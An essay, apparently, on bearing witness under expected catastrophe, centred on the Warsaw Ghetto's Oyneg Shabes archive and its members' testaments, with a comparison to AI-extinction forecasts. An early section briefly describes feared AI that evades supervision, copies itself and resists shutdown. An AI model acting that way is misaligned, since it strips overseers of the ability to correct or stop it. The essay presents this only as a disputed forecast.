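# Documenting and bearing witness when catastrophe seems certain

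## What does it mean to bear witness when disaster seems certain?

On 3 August 1942 a schoolteacher, Israel Lichtensztajn, and two of his former students, Dawid Graber, 19, and Nachum Grzywacz, 17, buried ten tin boxes of papers under a school building in the Warsaw Ghetto. German police were closing off nearby streets and sending their residents to the Treblinka death camp. Each of them left a testament in the boxes, a short personal statement by someone who expects to die. *Monday, August 3, 4 p.m* (Majchrowska, 2019) prints parts of these testaments. Grzywacz had heard a few days earlier that police had blocked his parents' street, and did not know what had become of them. He asked his readers to remember his name. He and Graber were sent to Treblinka that same week, according to Batorski, in *The Archive’s guardian, teacher, man of letters. Israel Lichtensztajn*, and Lichtensztajn probably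 died the following April.

The boxes held part of the secret archive of Oyneg Shabes ("Joy of the Sabbath", also spelled Oneg Shabbat), a group that the historian Emanuel Ringelblum founded and led. Its members were bearing witness, which means recording or telling what one has seen or suffered so that others will know it happened. They did it for posterity, the later readers such a record is meant for, whether or not they ever exist.

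Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, now expect human extinction. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has written of "dying with dignity". The two cases are very different, since one is a genocide that took place and the other is a disputed forecast. But both raise the question of whether acting for the record or for dignity has real meaning when people expect to lose everything, or is a quiet way of accepting defeat.

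### The ghetto and the forecast

Warsaw had the largest Jewish community in Europe before the war, more than 350,000 people. German authorities sealed the ghetto in November 1940 and held over 400,000 Jews in its 1.3 square miles. Hunger and disease killed 83,000 people by the middle of 1942. On 22 July, SS and police units began the mass deportation to Treblinka, and by 21 September they had sent about 265,000 people there and killed about 35,000 more inside the ghetto. They came back in January 1943 for some of the roughly 60,000 who were left, met armed resistance, and withdrew after seizing about 5,000. When they returned on 19 April to empty the ghetto, the uprising began, and they took four weeks to suppress it. These figures come from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Warsaw*.

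Lichtensztajn did not believe the Germans' announcement of a resettlement in the east. After ten days of deportations, Lichtensztajn, in *Ten Days of the "Relocation Aktion" [Tran-settlement] of Warsaw Jewry*, wrote that the people on the trains were going "certainly to be shot or gassed". He therefore had a fairly accurate idea of what was coming when he went down to the cellar.

The AI researchers fear something that has not happened. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad fears. One is that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon, for example to make new diseases. The other is that people will lose control of it. A system with goals its makers did not intend could evade supervision, copy itself, resist shutdown, and do damage on a scale nobody can stop. Loss of control could come quickly if AI systems help to build stronger successors before humans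 understand what they have built.

Nobody knows how likely any of this is, and the estimates cover nearly the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of above 95% from Yudkowsky and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Scribner reports that Hinton says anyone who gives such a number is guessing. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like this sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Some estimates also count only extinction, while others include a future in which humans survive but have permanently lost control.

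O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers and found that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is decent evidence that Yudkowsky's outlook is unusual in the field, but weaker evidence about the danger itself, because a researcher can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about something nearer. The answers also date from the summer of 2024, and some well-informed people have since become more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, though a takeover need not mean extinction.

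### Margalit's moral witness

In *The Ethics of Memory*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2002) describes the "moral witness", a much narrower category than the ordinary witness, who might only have seen a robbery and described it to the police. He starts from a story that the poet Anna Akhmatova told about Stalin's terror. She had spent seventeen months queuing outside a prison in Leningrad when a woman behind her, lips blue with cold, asked in a whisper whether Akhmatova could describe this. She said that she could. Margalit calls someone who takes on that task a moral witness.

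Margalit holds that a moral witness must know at first hand both evil and the suffering it causes. A flood survivor does not qualify, because nobody inflicted the suffering. Someone who leaks an evil plan in order to stop it does not qualify either, because the suffering has not happened yet. The central case is a victim, but Margalit allows that an onlooker can sometimes count. His example is a nun in Istanbul who watched the massacre of the Armenians from her window and took great risks to report it.

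He thinks a moral witness must be in danger, either as one of the people under attack or for keeping the record. The members of Oyneg Shabes faced both dangers.

Margalit also requires a moral purpose, which rules out some very good reporting. Curzio Malaparte travelled with the Axis side as a war correspondent, presumably took some risk in keeping his diary, and described atrocities brilliantly in his book *Kaputt*. But he strikes Margalit as more amused than disturbed by the horrors, and as valuing them only as good stories.

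Margalit argues that the moral witness needs only a "rather sober hope" that somewhere, at some time, there will be a moral community willing to listen. He deliberately keeps this requirement modest to distinguish the moral witness from the religious martyr, who trusts that God will put things right in the end. Yet he thinks that inside a camp, where the guards' power looks permanent, even this hope takes something close to a leap of faith. He compares the witness to castaways who put a message in a bottle, who can rationally hope for a great deal while expecting very little. Unlike the castaways, though, the witness has something to lose by trying.

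Margalit then considers an even weaker hope. Victor Klemperer, a Jewish scholar who kept a diary through the Nazi years in Germany, may have had no hope of an outside reader. Margalit suggests that Klemperer was perhaps writing to his future self, who might turn out to be the only decent person left. Margalit calls this the minimal hope of a moral witness, and admits that it may be too weak to accomplish much.

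The three people in the cellar could not hope to be read by their future selves. "I know we shall not last," Lichtensztajn wrote in his testament, which the website 70 Voices quotes. Margalit remarks that the martyr testifies and dies, whereas the moral witness "has to live in order to serve". This would exclude anyone who left a testament and died soon afterwards, which seems too strict, and Margalit does not hold to it very firmly himself. He calls the diary of Adam Czerniaków, the head of the ghetto's Jewish council, arguably the most compelling of the era, and Czerniaków killed himself on the second day of the deportations. Because a document can outlast its author, someone who expects to die soon can still hope to be heard, but only by other people.

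Researchers who warn of AI extinction fit Margalit's account badly for a different reason. Nobody has yet suffered the extinction they describe, so they are not moral witnesses to it and are closer to the person who leaks the plan. It is also unclear whether a machine pursuing the wrong goal would count as evil in Margalit's sense or as something more like the flood, although the flood comparison is complicated by the people who chose to build the machine. The researchers can still bear witness in the ordinary sense, by recording what they have seen of how people built the technology and who objected.

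### What a record can do

People who keep a record when disaster seems certain usually have several purposes, which are easy to confuse. They may want to warn people who can still act, provide evidence against those responsible, preserve the memory of what was lost, or affirm the worth of the people who made the record.

A warning is useful only if it arrives in time. Grzywacz wrote that the three wanted to stay alive "to alert the world", but nobody could read the papers in a box under a cellar floor until someone dug it up. Graber seems to have understood this. The BBC's *Warsaw Ghetto* quotes him looking forward to a day when the papers would "scream the truth at the world", and he wrote of better times to come. By then, a warning would be too late for Warsaw's Jews and could at most help other people.

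Evidence gathered during a catastrophe can still be used afterward. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Oneg Shabbat Archive* describes how the group collected material place by place on what the Germans had done, who gave the orders and who helped, hoping it would serve justice after the war. Gustawa Jarecka, a typist for the Jewish council, secretly gathered documents for the archive. "We note a proof of guilt which is useless for ourselves," she wrote in September 1942, in a text that the National WWII Museum's *Emanuel Ringelblum and the Oyneg Shabes Archive* reproduces. Four months later, she and her two sons died on the way to Treblinka.

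Preserving a memory requires only a reader who cares, not the court and living culprit that a trial needs. Lichtensztajn wanted no thanks or monument, but he asked people to remember his wife, the painter Gela Seksztajn, and their small daughter.

Affirming the worth of the makers is the hardest of the four to define. The idea is that a person who keeps a careful record is still acting as an observer and a judge, even though the persecutors intend that no such person survive. Jarecka listed among her motives "a will to justify one's life". Margalit makes a similar point when he contrasts the moral witness with the political witness, who gathers evidence to use in the fight. He says the pure moral witness sees value in the testimony itself, whatever comes of it.

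Warning, evidence and memory all need a reader, but affirmation may not, and much of the argument about whether these acts mean anything depends on whether it does. Margalit's reading of Klemperer's diary supports the view that it doesn't. He finds in the diary the old rabbinic instruction to be a human being where there is none, which a person can follow with nobody watching. Graber's testament is harder to interpret. Near the end he wrote, "Now we can die in peace," as the Melbourne Holocaust Museum's *Showcase 16* quotes him, because the three had fulfilled their mission. But the mission was to get the papers to somebody, so his peace may have depended on the hope of a reader. He still had that hope when he wrote, so the testament cannot show how he would have felt without it.

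### Certain for whom?

It also matters whose destruction seems certain. Bearing witness is least puzzling when someone is sure only of their own death. They can still warn the living, accuse a murderer or write letters to their children, and their words can have an effect even though they won't live to see it.

The members of Oyneg Shabes came to expect the end of their people, or at least of the Jews of Poland. Ringelblum wrote in March 1944 that the Germans had already murdered 95% of Polish Jews and that the rest, himself included, did not expect to survive. The group therefore expected to lose the readers a writer would most naturally have in mind, those who shared their language and knew their streets. They could still write for others. Lichtensztajn addressed his "brothers and sisters overseas", and there would be historians after the war, and judges if Germany lost. But a few members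 of the group survived, and they led searchers to the ten boxes in September 1946.

Extinction differs in kind from other catastrophes because it would leave no court to hear evidence and no descendants to remember. Keeping a record for either purpose would be pointless unless something other than a human found it. A warning can still be useful until the catastrophe happens, but someone who is truly certain of extinction believes that any warning will fail. For that person, the only remaining reason to bear witness is affirmation, and only if affirmation doesn't require a reader.

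Hardly anyone is completely certain of disaster. Yudkowsky's estimate of "above 95%" for extinction still leaves a small chance of survival, which is an ordinary practical reason to keep working when eight billion lives are at stake. By August 1942 Lichtensztajn had watched the police empty his neighbours' houses for almost two weeks, whereas the case for near-certain extinction rests on arguments about machines nobody has built yet. Other people who know the field well find those arguments unconvincing.

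## How did the Oyneg Shabes archive work, and what did its members want from it?

Oyneg Shabes had been at work for almost two years when Lichtensztajn and his students went down to the cellar in August 1942. About sixty people took part at one time or another. For most of that time they were collecting material for a history of Jewish life under the German occupation, which they assumed somebody would write after the war. They had done much of this work before they understood that the Germans meant to kill nearly everyone the material described.

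### Ringelblum before the war

Emanuel Ringelblum grew up in Galicia, then part of Austria-Hungary, and as a teenager joined Poalei Tsiyon, a party that combined Zionism with Marxist socialism. He earned a doctorate in history from the University of Warsaw in 1927. By 1939, when he was 38, he had published 126 scholarly articles, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Emanuel Ringelblum and the Creation of the Oneg Shabbat Archive*. He wrote them while working as a schoolteacher and a relief worker.

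The historian Samuel Kassow, in *Documenting Catastrophe*, traces the archive's methods to these years. Ringelblum thought Jewish history had to be about more than rabbis, scholars and businessmen, and he wanted to write about apprentices, women, beggars and the poor. Such people leave few papers, and hostile officials wrote many of the records about them. Scholars at YIVO, the Yiddish research institute in Vilna, therefore asked ordinary Jews to gather documents and folklore, which they called *zamling*, or collecting. They also sent out questionnaires. Ringelblum already saw such work partly as a debt to the dead. In an article about obscure Jewish jesters in eighteenth-century Warsaw, he said he was naming them so that people would remember them.

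Ringelblum learned to organise through relief work. In 1930 he joined the American Jewish Joint Distribution Committee, a charity that supported nearly 900 free-loan societies in Poland and insisted that local Jews put aside their party quarrels to run them. In the autumn of 1938 Germany expelled thousands of Polish Jews, and about 6,000 were stranded, cold and hungry, in the border town of Zbąszyń. He spent five weeks there and set up a welfare office, a legal section and a migration department.

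Meir Korzen, a former colleague of Ringelblum, wrote in 1955 that before the war people had known Ringelblum more as an organiser than as an original historian. Kassow thinks this undersells Ringelblum's scholarship but is partly right, and that the archive was lucky to have an organiser. He thinks Yitzhak Schiper and Meyer Balaban, the most accomplished Jewish historians in Poland, would not have organised a collective project like this.

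Ringelblum had just come back from a Zionist congress in Geneva when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Many Jewish leaders fled Warsaw, and his brother-in-law begged him to go too. Ringelblum told the journalist Rachel Auerbach, who was planning to leave, that not everybody had the right to run.

### Collecting under cover

Ringelblum began alone. In an account of the archive that JewishGen reproduces, he says he wrote down each evening what he had heard that day, until he had hundreds of closely written pages. In May 1940 he began recruiting helpers, with Hersh Wasser, a refugee from Łódź, as secretary. They became a formal group that November, when the Germans sealed the ghetto. An executive committee met on Saturday afternoons, which explains the code name. It raised money, set research topics and decided whom to recruit.

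Many of the recruits came through the Aleynhilf ("self-help"), the ghetto's main Jewish relief organisation, which Ringelblum helped to lead. It ran soup kitchens, looked after refugees, and created jobs for teachers, writers and scholars who might otherwise have starved. Most of the archive's staff lived on these jobs, and the group put most of its running costs through the Aleynhilf's budget. The jobs also disguised the archive's work well. Members asking questions in a refugee shelter looked like the relief workers they were, and an essay contest for young people could pass as a welfare project. The German authorities tolerated the Aleynhilf and, because of its American connection, treated it with some moderation until the United States entered the war.

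The arrangement was also morally awkward. Starving people saw Ringelblum and his colleagues as people who gave out jobs and food and looked after their own friends and party comrades. The archive contains a lot of criticism of the relief organisations its leaders ran, and Kassow finds little evidence of censorship. This is fairly good evidence of their honesty, since they could easily have left such complaints out. Ringelblum still had prejudices. He disliked the Bund, a rival Jewish socialist party, and was not completely fair to Adam Czerniaków, the head of the Jewish council.

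Members knew only as much as they needed to. Graber and Grzywacz, who sorted and packed the papers, knew nobody in the group except Lichtensztajn and Wasser. Only Lichtensztajn's small technical staff physically held the collection. Out of caution, the group also turned away people who could have helped, among them Schiper and Balaban, but the Gestapo never found the archive.

According to the National WWII Museum, Ringelblum told Wasser to collect as much as possible and let others sort it out after the war, because nobody could yet know what would be important. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum lists sweet wrappers, tram tickets, ration cards, theatre posters and doorbell codes for flats shared by dozens of tenants among the items collected. The archive also includes menus from ghetto cabarets that offered roast goose and fine wine, and hundreds of postcards from Jews in the provinces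 who were about to be deported to an unknown destination.

The members wrote or commissioned much of the rest themselves. According to the Jewish Historical Institute's *The Underground Archive of the Warsaw Ghetto*, they prepared questionnaires and outlines, took notes during interviews and later expanded the notes into longer reports. For selected towns, they tried to get several kinds of document so that one could be checked against another. Interviewers in the crowded refugee shelters risked catching typhus. Another page from the Jewish Historical Institute describes how Daniel Fligelman, a student and refugee, transcribed, edited and copied testimonies. The group tried to make two or three handwritten copies of everything.

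Ringelblum wanted people to write immediately, both because they might be dead the next day and because he had noticed how quickly a new hardship changed people's view of the old one. By the end of 1939 the difficult pre-war years already seemed easy, and in the summer of 1942 even the ghetto of the year before seemed like a paradise. Anyone who waited would leave out things that had mattered a great deal at the time.

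### Cecylia Słapakowa's interviews with women

In 1941 the group began its most ambitious project, a study called "Two and a Half Years". It planned to write 1,600 pages on about eighty subjects, including children, religion, corruption, smuggling and relations with Poles and Germans. Each subject had a team leader, and Ringelblum asked for several points of view on each, such as those of both religious and secular Jews. The economist Jerzy Winkler wrote about trade with the world outside the wall, and Peretz Opoczynski wrote about the house committees and the post office. Contributors also produced more than 400 studies of small towns, which Ringelblum called the archive's crown jewel.

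Cecylia Słapakowa, a journalist and translator, studied women for the archive. She had worked on a Polish edition of Simon Dubnow's twelve-volume history of the Jews, and the Jewish Women's Archive's *Cecila Slepak*, which spells her name differently, describes her home as a meeting place for Jewish intellectuals. From about December 1941 until at least the following May, she interviewed women of different classes and occupations. Majchrowska's *The winners of life. Cecylia Słapakowa* puts their number at 17, though other counts give 16.

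She asked each woman how she had lived before the war, what the occupation had changed and how she was managing now. She wrote up each woman's answers as a short biography that identified her only by initials. One of the women was Basia Temkin, a librarian who had set up a children's library in the ghetto. Temkin said this was more satisfying than her old job at the city library because she could see at once that she was helping children prepare for life after the war.

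Słapakowa hoped that, after the war, her work would change how Jewish society thought about women. Majchrowska finds in the interviews a real shift in women's social role, along with much praise for their courage and versatility. But the interviews cover only sixteen or seventeen people, whom Słapakowa picked herself, and she seems to have admired resourcefulness most, so they can't show how common it was in a ghetto of 400,000.

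The interviews are better evidence of what people thought before they knew how things would end. One includes a remark about "flashes of creative activity" amid the chaos and new forces building a base for the future. Kassow doubts that anyone could have written this after the war, because what survivors knew by then would have overwhelmed what they had felt earlier. That seems a strong argument for the method. Słapakowa probably handed in her notebook shortly before the deportations began in July 1942. According to Ringelblum, she and her daughter died at Treblinka. Temkin escaped from the ghetto and survived.

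### From history to evidence

News of mass murder elsewhere reached Warsaw at the beginning of 1942. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and research centre, says the group had planned to organise its material towards the end of 1941, but gave this up to concentrate on recording deportation and killing. The Jewish Historical Institute also dates the change to early 1942. The members began to document the destruction of one Jewish community after another and pass what they learned to the Polish underground, which got some of it to London.

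However, Słapakowa was still interviewing women that May, and Kassow describes the big study as in full swing when the deportations started. For about six months, the group seems to have collected proof that the Germans were wiping out other towns while also preparing a social history of its own. Doing both made sense because many members did not yet think Warsaw was certain to be next.

The deportations ended the study. At an emergency meeting in the last week of July, everyone was told to hand in their material for burial, and the team leaders gave up their raw notes and half-finished questionnaires. In case they died, the members arranged for responsibility for the collection to pass down the executive committee in an order they had agreed earlier, and they decided where it should go after the war, according to the introduction to a volume of Wasser's papers on Ebookpoint. One member's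 diary entry for 29 July mentions YIVO, which had by then moved to New York, as a possible home.

After that, the group's work looked much more like gathering evidence for a trial. Members saved the German posters that announced the deportation and the desperate appeals of people waiting for the trains. Auerbach interviewed Abraham Krzepicki, who had escaped from Treblinka, and filled more than a hundred pages with his testimony. By November the files included a count of who was left. The National WWII Museum reports that the ghetto had held 51,458 children under ten before the deportations and that 498 remained.

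Ringelblum wanted a tribunal that would judge "the Jewish, Polish, and German perpetrators", as the Jewish Historical Institute quotes him in the introduction to its English edition of the archive. Kassow notes that the papers from the deportation contain much anger at other Jews, who are mentioned far more often than the Germans. Members turned even on close friends. Lichtensztajn wrote an outburst against Ringelblum at the end of July, and it is in the same file as his testament.

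Ringelblum and Schiper disagreed about whether anyone would believe them. Schiper, whom the group had kept out, told a fellow prisoner at the Majdanek camp in the summer of 1943 that "nobody will want to believe us", because the disaster was one for the whole civilised world. Ringelblum thought people would believe the evidence if it was thorough enough. This is probably why he insisted on recording things that embarrassed his own side, since a collection that flattered the Jews of Warsaw would have been easy to dismiss.

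They also did not all have the same readers in mind. Auerbach later wrote that they had prepared the record "for other Jews" anywhere in the world. Wasser remembered Ringelblum insisting that the archive was not a matter only of Jews, for Jews and by Jews. Ringelblum, a Marxist, believed that what had happened to them was part of everyone's history. Gustawa Jarecka, whom he asked in September 1942 to write a report on the deportation, similarly hoped to throw the record like a stone under history's wheel. According to the Jewish Historical Institute's foreword to the same edition, she was a socialist who had expected history to move towards decency until she saw Germans murdering children in the street, and she now hoped that her readers would be shocked enough to push it in another direction. She finished only the introduction before the Germans deported her.

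Kassow's *Who Will Write Our History?*, quoted by the National WWII Museum, describes what Ringelblum thought the archive was for once most of the people whose history it recorded were dead. He realised that it could do little to save the victims but could still help to condemn the killers. He also thought that failing to record what one saw would be the final surrender, and he kept hoping that historians could teach the post-war world something that would prevent another genocide.

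Ringelblum increasingly wrote to commemorate people as well. While hiding in the last months of his life, he composed portraits of murdered teachers, writers and party leaders, including Schiper. He also wanted historians to know about the ordinary people who had looked after their neighbours' children and then gone to their deaths without anyone recording their names. He had said much the same about the jesters before the war, so his wish to commemorate people did not begin with the despair of his last months.

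### What the testaments ask for

Lichtensztajn, his wife and Graber wrote their testaments between 31 July and 3 August 1942. All three expected to die, but they wanted different things from the reader.

Graber wrote to "the coming generations", whom he imagined living in a free socialist world. Poetry in Hell's *Three Wills* (1947), a translation of an article by Auerbach, gives a long extract from what he wrote. He describes how happily the three of them received each new batch of material and how they dug the hole for the boxes. He says they would not reveal the place under torture. In the version at the Melbourne Holocaust Museum, he refuses thanks and hopes that the treasure will "fall into good hands". He wants readers to remember his time, and that some people then had the courage to do this work. He says plainly that making a piece of history mattered more than individual lives, and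 he seems to have included his own.

Lichtensztajn was about 38 and had a wife and a small child, and his testament is more personal. He asks people to remember his family, and he wants his brothers and sisters overseas to know where his remains are. One translation has "in Eretz Israel", the Land of Israel, instead of "overseas", which would make his audience much narrower. He writes briefly and rather proudly about the archive. In the Posen Library's translation, *Last Testament*, he hopes it will survive because it would be the finest thing the group had achieved in a gruesome time.

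He ends in a quite different tone, calling the Jews of Eastern Europe a redeeming sacrifice for the Jewish people and writing, "I believe that the nation will survive." This is surprisingly religious language for a socialist, and it brings him closer to Margalit's martyr, who trusts that things will come right in the end, than to a witness with only a sober hope. It also shows the limit of his certainty, since he expected to die with his family and most of the people he knew but did not expect the end of the Jews.

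His wife, Gela Seksztajn, wrote on 1 August. She specialised in painting children, and before the war she had been preparing an exhibition called "The Jewish Child". When Ringelblum decided to bury the archive, Lichtensztajn gave her one of the boxes, and she had to choose which pictures to put in it. According to Majchrowska's *To bring out the beauty of every child*, she packed 309 works and rolled up the watercolours that were too big. She left dozens of oil paintings behind.

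She says goodbye to her friends, to her pictures and then to the Jewish people. She asks for no praise, only that some memory remain of herself, her daughter and her paintings. In her testament she also bequeaths the pictures to a Jewish museum that she expects somebody to build after the war. Her last request, quoted by Yad Vashem, is the only one that would help strangers: "Never again allow such a catastrophe." She writes that she is calm, because although she has to die, she has done her job.

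Her calm resembles Graber's peace and raises the same difficulty, since she too was counting on a reader. Anyone in the ghetto who thought nobody would ever dig up the box and read what was inside had little reason to write a letter for it.

### When did they become certain?

On 8 July 1942, two weeks before the deportations began, group member Abraham Lewin wrote in his diary that the ghetto had perhaps escaped the slaughter (the Jewish Historical Institute prints the passage). Lewin knew about the massacres in Vilna and Lwów, but thought the work Jews did in German workshops might be protecting Warsaw. He had heard that one German workshop owner told his Jewish workers not to worry, because they would be the last to be shot.

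Kassow judges that Ringelblum, too, refused for a long time to believe the worst. He was not simply optimistic, since in May 1942 he asked in his diary whether the Aleynhilf should keep sharing its food equally, which might save nobody, or choose a few people to keep alive. But this question only made sense if some people could still be saved.

The mood changed within days of the first trains. By the end of July Lichtensztajn was writing of gas. A diary entry for 28 August, printed by the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, records a long talk with Dawid Nowodworski, who had escaped from Treblinka. Afterwards the diarist considered it "beyond any doubt" that the Germans meant to kill everyone on the transports. The diarist wrote that Nowodworski only confirmed what the diarist and others already knew, so people had evidently been fairly sure already and wanted to be surer.

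Seksztajn and Lichtensztajn still tried to survive after writing their testaments. Seksztajn had called herself certain to die on 1 August. On 22 September, just after the mass deportation ended, she wrote to a manager at one of the German workshops to ask for a job, which might have protected her from the next deportation. Lichtensztajn added a note to her letter: "Nothing came out of it!" He also joined the preparations for armed resistance. The family hid in a building that belonged to the workshop and probably died there seven months later, in the first days of the uprising.

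The certainty was also sometimes mistaken. Auerbach handed in her own will with a packet of papers on 26 July, but she survived and held the packet again. In a notebook from the same period, she compared the ghetto to a sinking ship whose passengers see terrible things that will vanish along with them. If no witness survived, she wrote, "let the witnesses be our descriptions". She was taking a precaution while total destruction was still only a possibility.

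### Ringelblum's death

The members buried two more caches in 1943. In February Ringelblum and Lichtensztajn put the papers from the previous six months into two large milk cans and buried them under the same school, at 68 Nowolipki Street. On 18 April, the day before the uprising, members buried a metal cylinder under a brush-makers' workshop at 34 Świętojerska Street.

Ringelblum had escaped from the ghetto in March with his wife, Judyta, and their son, Uri. He went back the next month and was there when the fighting broke out. The Germans caught him and sent him to the Trawniki labour camp. That summer Adolf Berman, Basia Temkin's husband and a friend of Ringelblum's from his party, sent a Polish man and a Jewish woman to get him out. They brought him to the crowded underground bunker in Warsaw where his family was hiding.

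He wrote there until the end. His main work was a study of how Poles and Jews had treated each other during the war. In the introduction, he compared himself to a scribe about to copy a Torah scroll, who knows that the smallest mistake would spoil the whole manuscript. His conclusions about Poland were harsh, but he rejected the charge that all Poles had been glad to see the Jews murdered, and noted that Poles were risking their lives to hide him. He hoped the study would improve relations between the two peoples after the war.

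On 1 March 1944 Ringelblum wrote to Berman that they might both die, and asked who would then be able to find the archive. A few days later an informer betrayed the bunker where he was hiding. Other Jewish prisoners in the Pawiak prison planned to save him by getting him onto a work detail, and one of them, Yekhiel Hirschaut, went to his cell to tell him. The Gestapo had been torturing Ringelblum, and his son Uri was sitting on his lap. Ringelblum asked what would happen to his wife and child. When Hirschaut said nothing, Ringelblum refused to leave them. The Germans shot the family, everyone else they had caught in the bunker, and two of the Poles who had helped to hide them.

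### How the caches came to light

Three members of Oyneg Shabes survived the war: Auerbach, Hersh Wasser and his wife Bluma. Hersh Wasser was one of the few who had known where the archive was hidden. Lichtensztajn wrote in his testament that he had confided in nobody else, and according to The Jewish Chronicle's *A new initiative will translate the works of Rachel Auerbach*, by 1946 Wasser was the only person alive who knew where the papers were.

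The buried archive was still hard to reach because the Germans had reduced the ghetto to rubble, and even finding a particular house number was difficult. The survivors had to press the Jewish leaders of liberated Poland to search at all. Auerbach (1946) says in *How the Ringelblum Archive was Unearthed* that the effort dragged on for a year and a half before an engineer, Herman Sobel, returned to Poland and drew up a proper plan. At the end of August 1946, workers began to clear tons of debris from a small area above the old school. They sank a shaft, broke through the vault of a cellar and put in a pipe for air. Then they pushed a long spike into the earth, centimetre by centimetre, until it struck something hard.

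The searchers found the tin boxes on 18 September. According to some later accounts, Auerbach led the search or stood beside the hole. By her own account, she was on her way from Łódź and learned of the find the next morning, when somebody asked whether she had seen the boxes. She had been sitting for more than an hour outside the room that held them. She counted eight boxes, while the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and the Jewish Historical Institute both give ten.

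Water had got into the boxes. The art historian Józef Sandel, who unpacked Seksztajn's pictures, found them soaked and had to fasten each one to the floor before the wet paper shrank and stuck to the next. Many other papers and photographs had rotted. Kassow thinks part of what the members buried that August is probably lost for good.

Polish construction workers found the milk cans by accident on 1 December 1950, under the same ruined school. The papers inside were in much better condition than those in the tin boxes. Even if Wasser had died, builders might eventually have found the boxes too, but four more years in wet ground might have left little to read.

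The two finds together contain about 6,000 documents. The Mémorial de la Shoah, the Holocaust memorial in Paris, gives a total of 35,369 pages, 25,540 from the boxes and 9,829 from the cans. Most are now at the Jewish Historical Institute in Warsaw. Searchers have looked for the metal cylinder more than once, including towards the end of the twentieth century, but have never found it. The Chinese embassy now stands on the site.

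## What did the archive change, during the war and after it?

Besides burying papers, the archive's members sent reports out of the ghetto during 1942, hoping that the Polish underground and the Allied governments would act on them. Historians can trace one of these warnings most of the way from a burial pit in western Poland to the BBC, so it is a fairly good test of what effect the archive had while its members were still alive.

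### The man from Chełmno

In December 1941 the Germans began killing Jews at Chełmno, a village in the part of Poland they had annexed. Guards made people undress, forced them into vans and piped the exhaust fumes inside. Other Jews had to bury the bodies in a forest clearing. One of them was Szlama Ber Winer, a man of about thirty from the town of Izbica Kujawska. Majchrowska, in *This is probably the last letter I’m writing to you*, quotes his account of hearing over lunch that his parents and brother were in the graves.

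On 19 January 1942, after two weeks at Chełmno, Winer escaped through the small window of a truck. He later wrote that he had wanted to save his life and let the world know. He reached the rabbi's house in Grabów that day and told everyone who came what he had seen. The rabbi began writing to other communities. Ynetnews' *How Jewish escapees first exposed Nazi death camps* quotes a line from a letter, "what has until now been kept in silence must be made public".

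Winer then made his way to Warsaw, where Hersh and Bluma Wasser took down his testimony in February. They gave him the false name Jakub Grojanowski, so many histories refer to the Grojanowski Report, while others call him Szlamek. The group already knew that the Germans had shot huge numbers of Jews further east, but could think of those massacres as local. After hearing about the gas vans, the members concluded that this was the start of a plan to kill all the Jews.

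They turned his testimony and some other material into a report called "The Events in Chełmno". The Jewish Historical Institute's *The Ringelblum Archive*, the English edition of the group's own reports and bulletins, traces what happened to it. Henryk Woliński, who handled Jewish affairs for the Home Army, the main Polish underground force, had a copy by 23 March. Two days later his colleague Antoni Szymanowski finished his own report, which borrowed some of the first one's facts and even its style. The news had travelled quickly so far, but the underground did not send Szymanowski's report to the Polish government in London until 23 June. The editors do not know why.

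By then Winer was dead. The group had sent him to relatives in Zamość, in the south-east, because they feared the police would find him in Warsaw. In early April he wrote to Hersh Wasser, in guarded language, that people there were going to a "cemetery" at Bełżec and that it was "the same death as in Chełmno". He had now warned the group about two killing centres. A few days later the Germans deported him to Bełżec and killed him.

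It is unclear when anything of his first reached London. The Mémorial de la Shoah's *Alerting the world* says a report from the group arrived in April. This is possible, since a copy of another report, written that month with "The Events in Chełmno" attached, survives in a London archive. But the Jewish Historical Institute says nobody knows when that copy got there.

The better-documented route went through the Bund, the socialist party that Ringelblum disliked. On 11 May its leaders in Warsaw wrote a letter to London describing the murders town by town and estimating that the Germans had already killed 700,000 Polish Jews. Sven Norrman, who represented a Swedish company in Warsaw, carried it out of the country. According to Majchrowska, the Bund had taken some of its information from "The Events in Chełmno". Winer's story therefore seems to have reached the outside world mainly through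 a rival party's letter, where it was one item among many.

### A great day for Oyneg Shabes

The letter reached London by early June, and the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews in Nazi-Occupied Countries* dates a first BBC report of the 700,000 deaths to 2 June. Szmul Zygielbojm, the Bund's representative on the Polish National Council, a kind of parliament in exile, spent the month pressing the British to let more of it be known.

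He had to press because British officials were reluctant to publish such news. According to Fleming's *Disseminating News of the Holocaust* (2017), the Ministry of Information had issued instructions the previous summer to limit atrocity stories and not to mention atrocities against Jews. Officials worried about antisemitism at home, public demands to take in refugees, and complications in the Middle East. In late June they relaxed these restrictions for a while, probably because the minister, Brendan Bracken, wanted this.

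The *Daily Telegraph* published the Bund's account on 25 June. A day later a short version appeared in a local newspaper in New Zealand. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Murder of Jews* (1942) reported "the greatest massacre in the world's history" and said that at Chełmno the Germans had killed 5,000 people from four towns and 35,000 from the Łódź ghetto in vans fitted as gas chambers, 90 at a time. The figures covered November to March, but Winer had escaped in January, so they cannot all have come from him.

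The BBC broadcast much the same figures early on 26 June, in a programme to which Zygielbojm also contributed. Members of Oyneg Shabes in Warsaw heard the broadcast on a secret radio and wrote it down. Ringelblum was overjoyed. He had resented the world's silence for months and suspected Polish officials of holding the news back so that it would not overshadow Poland's own suffering. In a diary entry excerpted in JewishGen's *Emanuel Ringelblum*, he calls 26 June a great day for the group and says their toil and constant fear have "not been in vain".

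In that entry Ringelblum wrote that the group had "perhaps saved hundreds of thousands of Jews from destruction" and that the near future would show whether this was so. But he also wrote that it was not important whether the news had the effect they wanted, because they had done their duty. Earlier that month he had thought only a sudden end to the war could save them, so he may have been more hopeful that Friday than usual.

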